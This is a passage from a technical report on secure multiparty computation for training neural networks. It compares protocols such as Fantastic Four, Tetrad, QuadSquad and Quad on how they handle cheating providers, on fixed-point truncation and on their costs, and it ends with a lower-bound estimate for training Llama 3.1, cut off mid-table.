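Providers 3 and 4 can both compute this 45. To share it, providers 2, 3 and 4 draw a random number, say 80, from a key that provider 1 lacks, and use it as the first piece. The second piece must then be 65, because 80 + 65 = 145, and the last two pieces are zero. Provider 1 still needs the 65, so provider 3 sends it and provider 4 sends a hash of it, as in Tetrad's joint-send. Provider 1 never sees the 80 and provider 2 never sees the 65, so neither learns the 45.

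Fantastic Four communicates six ring elements per multiplication or dot product, one for each pair of providers. This is one more than Tetrad. In return, the providers can discard shares right after using them and keep only a running hash for each combination of senders and recipient. Protocols with Tetrad's kind of preprocessing have to store material for every multiplication from the preprocessing phase until the online phase.

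### From four providers to three, and then to two

Suppose provider 1 receives 65 from provider 3 and a hash of 66 from provider 4. Provider 1 then broadcasts what it received from each of them. If only one of them objects that it sent something else, the suspects are that provider and provider 1. If both object, provider 1 is the cheat, since at most one provider lies. If neither objects, the suspects are providers 3 and 4. Provider 2 is never a suspect because it took no part in the exchange.

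When the accusations point to a single provider, the other three drop it and continue with a semi-honest protocol, which is safe because no cheat is left. When they point to a pair, say providers 3 and 4, Dalskov and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. The providers exclude one suspect by an arbitrary rule, such as the lower number. Here that is provider 3.
2. The other three turn their four-party shares into three-party shares without exchanging a message. Providers 1 and 2 add the third and fourth pieces, 91 and 76, to get 67. Provider 4 deletes its copy of the 91.
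3. They repeat the segment of the computation that failed and carry on, using a three-party protocol that is secure against one malicious party.
4. If another check fails, the cheat must be provider 4. Providers 1 and 2 exclude it, convert their shares again, and finish with a semi-honest two-party protocol.

The table shows the pieces of 42 at each step. In each column, the distinct pieces add up to 42 modulo 100, and no provider holds all of them.

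| Provider | At the start | Without provider 3 | Without provider 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 91, 76 | 58, 67 | 25 |
| 2 | 17, 91, 76 | 17, 67 | 17 |
| 3 | 17, 58, 76 | excluded | cleared |
| 4 | 17, 58, 91 | 17, 58 | excluded |

Two-party protocols are usually slow, but the second fault proves that provider 3 was honest, so it can return as a helper that supplies random values for the multiplications without receiving any of the data.

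In this example, the providers excluded an honest party first. Any rule for choosing between two suspects will sometimes pick the wrong one. The cheat can also influence who is suspected. After sending the false hash, provider 4 can stay silent, which puts provider 3 under suspicion with it, or deny having sent the hash, which implicates provider 1. Because the cheat may still be among the three remaining providers, they cannot switch to a semi-honest protocol yet. If they did exclude the cheat, they can't tell, so they keep the overhead of protection they no longer need.

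Exclusion matters little to a cloud company that trains a model for paying customers, because the customers receive the model. It matters more to a laboratory that takes part to get the model for itself. If provider 3 is such a laboratory and was honest, it knows that provider 4 lied and that it can trust providers 1 and 2, who together hold every piece of the weights. But providers 1 and 2 don't know whether provider 3 or provider 4 lied, so if they gave provider 3 the model, they might be giving it to the cheat.

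### How three providers check one another

Three providers have too few copies of each piece to check a multiplication with hashes. They instead use a secret random number r, a method Dalskov and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Abspoel and others. For every value x, the providers compute on shares of both x and r·x. At each check, they test whether the second value is still r times the first. A cheating provider that adds an error e to x would have to add r·e to r·x to pass the check, but it doesn't know r. With 40-bit security, its chance of going undetected is around one in a trillion.

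In the original method, the check revealed r, so the providers could not compute any further. Dalskov and colleagues keep r secret by doing one extra multiplication, which lets the providers check at regular intervals and continue, as a training run requires. When the computation switches from four providers to three, they also have to multiply every value they keep by r, which for a model means one multiplication per weight.

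The extra security bits lengthen each number from 64 to 104 bits, so a product takes 624 bits of communication instead of 384. The gap widens when the providers cut off surplus digits after the multiplication, as fixed-point arithmetic requires. The three-party protocol needs shared random bits for this step, and the providers must check that each one is 0 or 1. For values of up to 43 bits, the longest in the training tests, the published formulas give about 1.4 kilobytes per dot product with three providers and 144 bytes with four.

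Other three-party protocols send far less. *Fully Secure MPC and zk-FLIOP over Rings* describes a line of work in which the parties run a semi-honest protocol and then verify it in a step that needs little communication relative to the size of the computation. The three-party version of *SWIFT* uses this type of check. According to Dalskov and colleagues, the difficulty is the local arithmetic. They timed the polynomial multiplications that the check requires for 64-bit numbers and estimated that one processor core could do 22 secure multiplications per second, while their own protocol did more than 400,000 on the same setup. *SWIFT* reports similar running times for three and four providers, which doesn't fit this estimate, but Dalskov and colleagues found too little detail about its implementation to resolve the discrepancy.

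### What the benchmarks measured

Dalskov and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using Amazon cloud servers. They also ran already trained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) for MNIST and seconds per prediction for ImageNet.

| Task | Three providers, semi-honest | Four providers, active security | Three providers, active security |
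|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training, one layer | 12.2 | 22.1 | 92.7 |
| MNIST training, two layers | 28.2 | 42.4 | 451.5 |
| MNIST training, three layers | 33.8 | 51.1 | 573.7 |
| SqueezeNet prediction | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-50 prediction | 4.7 | 7.8 | 82.5 |
| DenseNet-121 prediction | 3.6 | 5.2 | 84.1 |

In this table, four providers with active security take between 1.4 and 1.8 times as long as three semi-honest ones, although Dalskov and colleagues conclude that the two setups perform about equally well. Their conclusion fits better on an easier task, telling fours from nines, where an epoch with two layers took 4.0 seconds with four providers and 3.7 with three. Someone also has to pay for the fourth server. For the two-layer network in the table, an epoch uses 170 server-seconds with four providers and 85 with three, so active security doubles the server time.

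That overhead is still small compared with that of the alternatives tested. CrypTFlow, an earlier three-party system, gets active security from a trusted execution environment (a sealed-off area inside a processor), which raised its time for a ResNet-50 prediction from 25.9 to 75.4 seconds.

After twenty epochs, with 16 bits kept after the binary point, the two-layer network classified 95.0% of the digits correctly and the three-layer network 92.9%. Dalskov and colleagues varied the number of bits on the task with fours and nines. With 12 bits, the two-layer network's accuracy fell from 96.2% after ten epochs to 91.4% after twenty, and with 8 bits training failed altogether. They saw similar drops with 13 bits, which *SWIFT* uses, and expect that precision to be too low for larger models.

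They also object to a common shortcut for cutting off digits, which gives a badly wrong result when a random mask overflows. With 64-bit numbers, the probability of this reached about one in a million for the longest values they met, and one epoch of the two-layer network on fours and nines involves more than nine million such operations. The training runs used a safer method, which raises the communication for a dot product in Fantastic Four from 10 ring elements to 18.

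### The cost of continuing

The last two columns of the table suggest how much training and prediction slow down after a fault. With two or three layers, training takes about eleven times as long once three providers have to guard against a cheat among themselves. The ratio is 4 for the one-layer network and between 11 and 16 for the ImageNet predictions. These ratios compare separate runs without faults. Dalskov and colleagues implemented only the versions with abort, because a robust protocol's performance depends so much on what the corrupt party does.

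A tenfold slowdown is tolerable in a computation of a few minutes, but if a fault occurs halfway through a ninety-day run, the remaining 45 days become 450. Repeating a failed six-hour segment would alone take two and a half days. A provider could avoid this slowdown by finishing the run in the clear, as in Tetrad's robust variant, so keeping the computation private adds more than a year to the run.

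The slow stage lasts only until the providers know who cheated. A second fault would identify the cheater and let them continue with faster semi-honest protocols. A saboteur therefore does the most damage by cheating once, surviving the exclusion, and then following the protocol. Robustness ensures that the honest providers would still get the correct model, but perhaps too late for it to be useful. They might do better to stop at the last checkpoint and replace both suspects. The two providers outside the dispute are certainly honest and together hold every piece of the checkpoint, so they could reshare it with two new providers.

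### A cheat that gives secrets away

Private robustness, as Dalskov and colleagues define it, means that the protocol contains no instruction to reveal data to an honest party. A corrupt party can still do so. At the start of the example, provider 3 lacks only the 91, so if provider 4 sends it that number, provider 3 can read the 42. Provider 4 could leak a finished model this way by sending one ring element per weight, or 8 gigabytes for a billion weights. If it also computed everything correctly, no check would fail.

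Dalskov and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that honest parties do not keep messages that fall outside the protocol. They acknowledge that privacy fails if the parties store all incoming data for long periods. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, in *MPC with Friends and Foes* (2020), explain why telling parties to delete such messages is not enough. Computers cannot always erase data reliably, and the parties may not know what to erase. Where a protocol leaves the sender some freedom, such as the choice of a random number, a cheat can hide secrets in a message that looks normal. An intruder may also break into an honest party's system later and find whatever it stored.

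Alon and colleagues therefore treat honest parties as curious, and call their definition security with friends and foes, or FaF security. Cryptographers usually define security by comparison with an imaginary trusted party that takes everyone's inputs and returns the outputs. A protocol is secure if someone who knows only the malicious parties' inputs and outputs could fabricate everything those parties see during the run, because this means they learn nothing else from it. Under (t, h)-FaF security, this must hold for up to t malicious parties and also for any group of up to h honest ones, even if the malicious parties send that group everything they know. The person fabricating the group's view may also use the malicious parties' inputs and outputs, because no protocol can stop a cheat from passing those on.

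Alon and colleagues prove that m parties can compute every function with FaF security and guaranteed output if and only if 2t + h < m, where t is the number of malicious parties and h is the number of curious ones. Tolerating one malicious and one curious party therefore requires at least four parties in total, or five if two curious parties might pool what they know.

The argument against three parties uses a simple task. Party A holds a secret string a, party C holds a secret string c, and party B holds scrambled versions of both, which it cannot unscramble. All three are supposed to learn a and c. At some point in any protocol, either A or C, say A, has a noticeably better chance of working out the output together with B than the other does. A stops at that point and sends B everything it has seen. B may now learn c, while C is left without the result. This could not happen with a trusted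 party, because A could deprive C of the output only by giving a false input, and then B would get nothing either. Even fairness is therefore impossible in general for three parties.

Fantastic Four has enough parties, but any two of them hold all the pieces. A four-party protocol that withstands two malicious parties would not solve the problem, because it could not guarantee an output. Tolerating more malicious parties does not always stop leaks either. Alon and colleagues construct protocols that are secure against t + 1 malicious parties but let t malicious parties pass secrets to an honest one.

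### What security against leaks costs

*Attaining GOD Beyond Honest Majority With Friends and Foes* (Hegde, Koti and colleagues, 2022) presents QuadSquad, a four-party protocol that meets the definition for one malicious and one curious party. (GOD stands for guaranteed output delivery.) QuadSquad splits each value into six pieces, one for every pair of providers. Even if provider 4 sends provider 3 everything it holds, the two still lack the piece that belongs to providers 1 and 2.

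Multiplication becomes much harder. The product of two shared values has 36 terms instead of 16, and only six of them are known to two providers who can check each other. Each of another 24 terms can be computed by a single provider, which has to prove to the rest that it did so correctly. No provider has both factors for the last six, so the providers compute these with oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without learning the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one. Hegde and colleagues prove that every four-party protocol with this level of security needs oblivious transfer, so a better design could make this step more efficient but could not remove it.

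After a fault, QuadSquad removes both suspects, so at least one honest provider always has to leave. The other two providers skip the slow three-party stage and finish with a semi-honest two-party protocol. They lack one piece of every value, the one the suspects shared, but both suspects committed to it beforehand, and an honest suspect will reveal it correctly.

The next table gives the communication in ring elements for one multiplication, as Hegde and colleagues calculated it.

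| Protocol | Who may see the data after a fault | Preprocessing | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrad-R | One honest provider | 2 | 3 |
| Fantastic Four | Nobody, if honest parties ignore leaks | none | 6 |
| QuadSquad, fair variant | Nobody; the run stops | 1,558 | 7 |
| QuadSquad, robust variant | Nobody | 3,110 | 7 |

Hegde and colleagues emphasise the online phase, where QuadSquad is close to its rivals. With servers in Australia, Asia and western Europe, a small MNIST network took 6.0 seconds online to make a prediction, compared with an estimated 1.7 for Tetrad. Online time is a reasonable measure for a service that answers occasional queries and can do its preprocessing overnight. Training uses up preprocessed material continuously, so the preprocessing counts in full. The preprocessing also grows with the length of a dot product. For the same prediction, each server exchanged a total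 of 746 megabytes when running QuadSquad's robust variant and 0.02 megabytes when running Tetrad.

Hegde and colleagues did not measure training, but their figures allow a rough estimate. An epoch for the two-layer MNIST network takes about 12 billion multiplications. The robust variant prepares 3,934 per second, so one epoch would take 36 days. Fantastic Four took 42 seconds, although on different machines and with a different network. Hegde and colleagues also ran the oblivious transfers on a single processor thread, so better code would narrow the gap, but it would not come close to closing it.

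A fifth provider might help more. One malicious and one curious party are a minority among five, and the proof that oblivious transfer is necessary doesn't extend to that case. *PentaGOD* (Koti, Kukkala and colleagues, 2022) presents five-party protocols for this setting. But the parties would have to find one more organisation that doesn't collude with anyone.

Newer systems often provide weaker guarantees. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, treats fairness and output delivery as optional additions to malicious security. *CryptDough* (2026), an engine for analysing shared data, stops the computation as soon as a party detects cheating. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that continues after a fault, even when most parties are corrupt, and the honest parties agree on the identity of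 every cheat. With this protocol, the providers would not have to choose between two suspects, but the paper tests it on predictions by linear models, which are far simpler to compute than training a neural network.

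## Keller and Sun: what active security costs in small training runs

Keller and Sun (2022), in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, compared eight security settings with two to ten parties, whereas Dalskov and colleagues compared three. The experiment is old and tiny by current standards, but it is useful because the training task stays the same while the protocol changes.

Keller and Sun mainly trained LeNet, a network from 1998 with two convolutional and two dense layers, on the MNIST digits. They also trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used MP-SPDZ, a software library that can run the same program under many MPC protocols. Each party had one Amazon server with 36 processor threads and no GPU, and all the servers were in the same zone.

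With three parties, LeNet passed 99% accuracy within the first hour and reached 99.2% after 25 epochs, or about 3.5 hours. Ordinary training of the same network was at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate. The paper's introduction gives 11 minutes per epoch, but its results table gives 513 seconds, which fits the total better. AlexNet reached about 64%, a few points below ordinary training, after ten epochs of 27 to 41 minutes each.

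Many earlier papers gave no such evidence, because their MNIST accuracy was either below 95% or came from a network trained without secure computation. Wagh and colleagues, who published two of the best-known systems, told Keller and Sun that their own accuracy figures did not reflect the secure computation.

However, the 3.5-hour run had only semi-honest security, so a verifier would need one of the slower protocols.

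### One network, eight security models

The table gives the time and total communication needed to train LeNet for one epoch. Keller and Sun extrapolated most of these figures from ten training steps, about 2% of an epoch.

| Parties | Corrupt parties tolerated | Security | Time per epoch | Communication | Time relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Semi-honest | 8.6 minutes | 0.77 TB | 1 |
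| 4 | 1 | Malicious | 20 minutes | 2.9 TB | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 | Malicious | 83 minutes | 9.1 TB | 9.7 |
| 10 | 1 or 8 | Semi-honest | 8.1 hours | 100 TB | 57 |
| 10 | 4 | Semi-honest | 36 hours | 434 TB | 253 |
| 2 | 1 | Semi-honest | 2.3 days | 52 TB | 384 |
| 3 | 2 | Semi-honest | 4.1 days | 272 TB | 696 |
| 10 | 9 | Semi-honest | 33 days | 13,876 TB | 5,524 |

The two rows for malicious security use the protocols from Fantastic Four. At these speeds, the full 25 epochs would take about 8 hours with four parties and about 34 with three. Active security with four parties multiplies the running time by 2.3 and, counting the extra server, triples the total machine time. The increase in running time is somewhat more than the factor of 1.4 to 1.8 that Dalskov and colleagues measured on simpler networks.

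Three parties with active security take 4.2 times as long as four. Providers would face this slowdown after excluding a suspect. It is smaller here than in Fantastic Four's tests with two and three layers, where it was a factor of eleven, so it evidently depends a lot on the network and the optimiser.

More parties also make training slower, even with an honest majority. With ten parties, up to four of them semi-honest, an epoch takes 36 hours. In the faster ten-party version, one party acts as a dealer that prepares all the random material. The data stay secret if the only corrupt parties are either the dealer or up to eight of the other nine, so Keller and Sun list this version as tolerating one or eight corruptions.

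 In practice, this means that the dealer must not collude with any other party.

### The price of giving up the honest majority

The protocols in the bottom three rows do not assume that most parties are honest, an assumption competing laboratories may be unwilling to make. Two semi-honest parties take 384 times as long as three. (Another table in the paper lists the same two-party figures under a smaller network, apparently by mistake.) The factor is 65 for the simplest network tested, which has three dense layers.

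The communication for a single exponential, an operation that the softmax function needs, separates the two kinds of protection:

| Setting | Communication for one exponential |
|---|---|
| Three parties, one semi-honest | 16 kbit |
| Three parties, one malicious | 323 kbit |
| Two parties, one malicious | 121,747 kbit |

With three parties, protecting against a malicious one multiplies the communication by 20. Going from three parties to two, so that the honest parties are no longer a majority, multiplies it by another 377. Computing one exponential then takes 15 megabytes of communication. The two-party protocol also uses 128-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, but this accounts for only a small part of the increase from three parties to two.

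The reason lies in the mixed terms of a product, such as x₁y₂. With replicated sharing among three or four parties, somebody always knows both factors, but with two parties, nobody does. They therefore use a Beaver triple, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply 3 by 5 with the triple 4, 6 and 24, the parties reveal 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 6 = 11. The product is then

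7 × 11 − 11 × 4 − 7 × 6 + 24 = 15

The parties can compute this on their shares because each term contains at most one secret number. But they need a fresh triple for every multiplication, and making one requires computationally intensive cryptography such as homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers. To guard against a malicious party, they must also prove that the triples are correct and, because no third party has a copy to compare, attach an authentication tag to every value.

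Keller and Sun did not time any training with both malicious parties and a dishonest majority. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues, 2020) reports an overhead for this combination of about 2 times on a local network and 2.7 times on a wide-area network, compared with semi-honest protocols for a dishonest majority. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a larger gap for a different task, testing whether small changes to an image can alter an MNIST network's answer. In MP-SPDZ with two parties, malicious security raised online time from 183 to 586 seconds and communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes, a factor of 8.7. For Keller and Sun's exponential, the corresponding factor is 150.

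Applying the last two factors to the 52 terabytes of a two-party LeNet epoch gives between 450 and 7,800 terabytes, roughly 150 to 2,600 times what four parties send to guard against one malicious party. The range is wide partly because such ratios depend on the baseline. Compared with a specialised semi-honest protocol that finished the robustness test in 4.3 seconds, the malicious version was 136 times slower rather than 3.2.

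### Storing fractions as whole numbers

To add two floating-point numbers, a computer has to compare their sizes and align their binary points, which is slow when the numbers are secret. *SoK: Truncation Untangled* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025) reports that the leading MPC protocol for floating-point addition takes 49 rounds of communication, while fixed-point addition takes none.

Keller and Sun keep 16 bits after the binary point, so values are multiples of 1/65,536. Each value has 31 bits in total, which limits its magnitude to about 16,000. The rest of the 64-bit ring element leaves room for products, which need more bits.

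Multiplication adds digits after the point. For example, if the parties keep one decimal digit after the point, they store 1.2 as 12 and 3.9 as 39. The product is 468, which stands for 4.68. To return to the original format, they must cut off a digit and keep either 46 or 47, a step called truncation. Without it, the fractional part would get longer with every multiplication, and in Keller and Sun's format it would fill all 64 bits after three multiplications in a row.

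The parties can't just cut the last digit off each piece. Suppose they work modulo 10,000 and have split 468 into 5,213, 2,947 and 2,308, which add up to 10,468. Without their last digits, the pieces are 521, 294 and 230, which add up to 1,045 instead of 46. The extra 1,000 comes from the 10,000 that the modulus would have removed, and the missing 1 is the carry from adding the last digits.

A common solution is a truncation pair: shares of a random number r that no party knows, and shares of the same number with its last digit removed. Suppose these are 3,715 and 371. The parties then proceed as follows:

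1. They add r to the secret 468 and reveal the sum, 4,183. The random r hides the secret.
2. They cut the last digit off the revealed number, which leaves 418.
3. They subtract their shares of 371 and obtain shares of 47.

Tetrad needs no extra messages to truncate a product because its multiplication already gives P1 and P2 the masked product z − r. P1 and P2 truncate that number, and P0 and P3, who know r, share a truncated r instead of the full one.

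If r had been 3,711, the sum would have been 4,179 and the result 46. The last digit of r determines the rounding. Because the secret ends in 8, any digit from 2 to 9 produces a carry and rounds the result up. This method, called probabilistic rounding, therefore gives 47 with probability 0.8 and 46 with probability 0.2, for an average of exactly 46.8.

Keller and Sun prove that probabilistic rounding introduces no systematic error into a matrix product. It also preserves very small weight updates. If an update is a fifth of the smallest step, rounding to the nearest value always discards it, whereas probabilistic rounding applies a full step one time in five. In the LeNet tests with 16 bits after the point, rounding to the nearest value gave worse results than probabilistic rounding. Using 32 or 64 bits did not improve the results further, and training diverged with 8 bits.

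The same example shows the overflow that Dalskov and colleagues warned about. If r is 9,715, the sum with 468 passes 10,000 and wraps to 183, so the parties end up with 18 − 971 = −953 instead of 47. The larger the secret relative to the modulus, the more often this happens. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues describe how researchers overlooked the problem in Piranha, an MPC framework whose developers recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit number. The developers' experiments had not drawn random masks, so these failures never appeared. A later paper, *Bicoptor 2.0*, found 15 bits more appropriate. Keller and Sun use a truncation method from earlier work by Dalskov and colleagues that doesn't need such a large safety margin.

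### Why nonlinear functions cost more

The next table gives the communication in Keller and Sun's semi-honest three-party protocol, with probabilistic rounding where an operation needs it.

| Operation | Bits sent | Relative to integer multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplication | 192 | 1 |
| Comparison | 668 | 3.5 |
| Truncation | 960 | 5 |
| Inverse square root | 9,455 | 49 |
| Division | 10,416 | 54 |
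| Exponential | 16,303 | 85 |

Truncating a product takes five times as much communication as the multiplication. In a dot product, the parties add up the products and truncate only the total, which saves communication and reduces rounding error.

A comparison is among the fastest operations on an ordinary processor, but in MPC it takes several rounds of messages. The parties subtract one number from the other and use shared bits to find the sign of the result, as for Tetrad's ReLU. The sign is the highest bit, which depends on the carries from all the lower positions, so some of the secure operations must wait for the results of others. LeNet needs one comparison for every ReLU and three for every group of four values in its max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each group.

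Division starts from a rough estimate and improves it through repeated multiplications, each followed by a truncation. For exponentials, Keller and Sun convert to powers of two and handle the whole and fractional parts of the exponent separately. To compute 2^5.25, the parties obtain shares of the bits of 5, which is 101 in binary. The two 1 bits give the factors 16 and 2, whose product is 32. A polynomial approximates 2^0.25 as 1.189, and multiplying this by 32 gives about 38.05. The parties must not learn any of the bits, so they compute a factor for every position, including those where the bit is zero.

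Some designers avoid exponentials by replacing softmax with ReLUs, as Koti and colleagues do in Tetrad. Keller and Sun found in earlier work that the savings don't justify the loss of accuracy. In LeNet, the savings would be small anyway, because softmax appears only at the end of the network. Keller and Sun's new method for exponentials sends 35 to 43% less data than its predecessor, but this reduces communication for the whole run by less than 1%.

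The choice of optimiser matters more. AMSGrad, a relative of the AdamW optimiser common in large runs, computes an inverse square root for every weight at every step. The simplest network has about 118,000 weights and takes 469 steps per epoch, so it needs 55 million inverse square roots per epoch. Each requires 9,455 bits of communication, for a total of about 65 gigabytes. Switching from plain gradient descent to AMSGrad raised this network's communication from 26 to 139 gigabytes per epoch and its time from 31 to 88 seconds. Accuracy after 15 epochs rose from 97.8% to 98.1%.

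### Which run the protocol certifies

An AI chip running the floating-point version of the same program on the same data would round differently at almost every step and end with different weights. A laboratory therefore can't train a model on its own chips and later confirm the exact weights with an MPC run.

Two MPC runs on the same data produce different weights even when both run without errors, because random masks determine the rounding. Reproducing a run exactly would require the same masks, data and program.

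Fixed-point training also changes the program in ways that a regulator might not expect. The Adam optimiser normally adds 10⁻⁸ to the square root in its update rule to prevent division by zero. Keller and Sun move this constant inside the square root so that they can use their faster inverse-square-root protocol. With 16 bits after the binary point, 10⁻⁸ would round to zero.

Approximations can do more damage. CrypTen, a machine-learning framework for MPC, approximates the exponential of x by (1 + x/512)^512. For x = −4, this gives 0.01803 instead of 0.01832, an error of more than 1%. When Keller and Sun trained LeNet with CrypTen, accuracy peaked at 96.7% and training eventually diverged. They attribute this to such approximations. A protocol with active security would have accepted that run as correct, because every party followed the agreed program.

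Truncation failures also pass the checks. If a mask overflows, all honest parties compute the same wrong number, so their copies match. Before the run, the parties therefore have to agree on the number of bits, the rounding method and every approximation, and test whether the resulting program trains properly. They can do this testing without MPC, because MP-SPDZ includes an emulator that does the same fixed-point arithmetic in the clear on one machine. Keller and Sun used it for most of their accuracy measurements.

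## From VGG16 to a frontier language model: what the run would cost

LeNet, with about 431,000 weights, is one of the smaller networks that Koti and colleagues used to test Tetrad. Their largest was VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier with, by their count, 138 million weights. They published the results in 2022, and nobody appears to have measured the training of a larger network with active security since.

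The four servers were in eastern Australia, South Asia, South-East Asia and western Europe. Each had 64 virtual processors, and each pair could exchange 40 megabytes per second. They trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Koti and colleagues timed one iteration (a forward and a backward pass for one batch) ten times and averaged the results. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 iterations. The last two rows of the table show the measurements multiplied by 391.

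| VGG16 with Tetrad | Faster variant | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|
| Online time per iteration | 25.9 seconds | 38.4 seconds |
| Total time per iteration | 182 seconds | 195 seconds |
| Communication per iteration | 29.5 GB | 22.2 GB |
| Cost per iteration | $5.15 | $4.00 |
| Time per epoch | 20 hours | 21 hours |
| Cost per epoch | $2,010 | $1,560 |

The faster variant needs fewer rounds of messages for each comparison but sends more data in preprocessing. Training for 25 epochs, the number Keller and Sun used for LeNet, would take about three weeks and cost between $39,000 and $50,000.

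About nine tenths of this cost is for the network. Koti and colleagues give Google's prices as $0.08 per gigabyte and $3.04 per server-hour, but the costs they report are about twice what these prices give. Their costs match to the cent at $0.16 per gigabyte, perhaps because they charged both the sender and the recipient for each gigabyte.

Latency is the time one iteration takes, and throughput is the number of iterations the servers complete per minute when they run several at once. For a three-layer network with 118,000 weights, an iteration takes 1.9 seconds online, but the servers complete 3,793 per minute, over 120 times as many as they could one after another. This is possible because each iteration spends most of its time waiting for small messages, and other iterations can use the connection meanwhile. Running iterations at the same time helps a cloud company with many customers,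 but it doesn't speed up a single training run, where each iteration needs the weights from the previous one.

Training VGG16 completes 2.6 iterations per minute when several run at once and 2.3 when they run one after another. The rates are close because a single iteration of a large network already keeps the connections busy. Neither rate includes preprocessing, which takes another 156 seconds per iteration. Even if the servers preprocessed the next iteration during the current one, they would finish only one iteration about every two and a half minutes.

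### Faster software and faster chips

Koti and colleagues wrote their code for benchmarking and expected GPUs to speed it up. Since then, researchers have improved both the protocol and the software. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents Quad, a four-party protocol with the same security threshold as Tetrad. Like Tetrad, Quad sends five ring elements per multiplication, but its four parties together do 12 local multiplications for each secure one, compared with 30 in Tetrad and 36 in Fantastic Four.

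They also wrote new software for Quad and several older protocols. On a 25 Gbit/s network, five of the six three- and four-party protocols they implemented passed a billion 32-bit multiplications per second. On the same servers, MP-SPDZ, the library that Keller and Sun used, reached about 7 million per second with four parties. Part of the time taken by the small training runs was therefore due to the software rather than the cryptography.

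That rate applies to independent multiplications, but training consists mostly of dot products. When Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues tested dot products with two older protocols, connections faster than 250 Mbit/s brought no significant benefit, because processor speed had become the limit. They measured between 108 and 341 Mbit/s between cloud servers on different continents, and over 2,000 Mbit/s within one city. So if providers in the same city used ordinary processors, arithmetic would limit the speed of their matrix products.

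Systematic comparisons of such software are recent. *Benchmarking Secure Multiparty Computation Frameworks for Real-World Workloads in Diverse Network Settings* (Harth-Kitzerow, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests four frameworks, including the one built for Quad, on six typical tasks drawn from more than 50 applications of MPC. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) surveyed the performance of MPC protocols and concluded that high overhead still limits their use, especially with malicious parties.

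GPUs shorten the arithmetic. In 2022, Watson, Wagh and Popa's *Piranha* moved three protocols to GPUs, including Fantastic Four, and cut training times by a factor of 16 to 48. It fully trained a VGG network in a little over a day. However, *Force*, by Dai, Duan and colleagues, classes Piranha's version of Fantastic Four as semi-honest, meaning that version would not expose a party that cheats. Force's own four-party system is also semi-honest. It trains up to 4.7 times faster than Piranha's four-party version, and each party does only one local multiplication for each secure one. Much of the difference from Quad's 12 local multiplications arises because Force has no redundancy for checking.

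Piranha also sacrificed accuracy for speed. Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Orca* that its approximations lowered VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67% in ordinary training to 55% in secure training. Orca trained much smaller networks with more faithful arithmetic and reached 59.6% in 45 minutes and 69% in 112 minutes. It sends 98 times less data than Piranha, but it relies on a trusted dealer that prepares large keys for two semi-honest parties, and reading those keys from disk became the bottleneck.

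The fastest systems thus all lack the property a verifier needs. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) states that secure training protocols "do not scale to modern Transformers", the type of network behind today's language models. It estimates how much a dataset would improve a buyer's model when either the buyer or the seller may be malicious. To avoid training the model under MPC, it approximates the effect of training with a linear formula. Even so, assessing one batch of data on a large Transformer took about two hours and required a dealer who follows the protocol.

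### Fine-tuning a language model

Researchers have trained Transformers under MPC, but only with semi-honest security and only by fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) gives figures for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers and roughly 300 million weights. One step of full fine-tuning on texts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took about ten minutes and 970 GB of communication between two parties on a 3 Gbit/s network.

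These two figures are inconsistent. In ten minutes, such a connection can carry 225 GB in each direction, or 450 GB in total. Sending 970 GB would take at least 22 minutes. Whichever figure is wrong, one step takes a lot of time and data transfer, even with a small model and no protection against cheating. According to the paper, guarding against malicious parties would require significantly more resources.

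Softmax in the attention layers took three quarters of the running time. Each layer computes a score between each token and every other token it can attend to, and softmax turns these scores into weights for an average. Doubling the length of a text doubles both the number of tokens and the number of scores per token, so the work quadruples.

A year later, fine-tuning took much less time and communication. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) left RoBERTa-large's original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the last eight layers. A run of 150 steps on short film reviews took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of communication per party. For full fine-tuning, *VeilTune* cites corresponding figures of 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes from *SecP-Tuning*. The adapter run reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the same training in the clear.

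Much of the saving comes from the original weights being public. Multiplying by a public number requires no communication, so matrix products accounted for only 9% of the data sent in a step built from standard MPC operations. Softmax, normalisation and the activation function accounted for nearly all the rest. The 150 steps processed only about 80,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

### A lower bound for 405 billion parameters

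Nobody seems to have published an estimate for pretraining a large language model under MPC with active security, so the estimate below is original to this report. It counts only the communication for multiplying by the weight matrices, so it is a lower bound for protocols that need as much communication per dot product as Tetrad.

The example is Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. It is no longer a leading model, but Meta published its dimensions, which developers of leading models rarely do. The largest version has 126 layers. Each token is a list of 16,384 numbers between layers, and a feed-forward block within each layer expands the list to 53,248 numbers. Adding up the sizes of all the matrices, including the tables that convert between tokens and numbers, gives about 406 billion weights, close to the advertised 405 billion. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

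The providers need one dot product for each output of a weight matrix in the forward pass, and one for each input in the backward pass to carry the gradient back to the previous step. Where several matrices share an input, the providers can combine the matrices' contributions into a single longer dot product. The next table gives the number of dot products per token in each layer.

| Part of the layer | Forward | Backward |
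|---|---|---|
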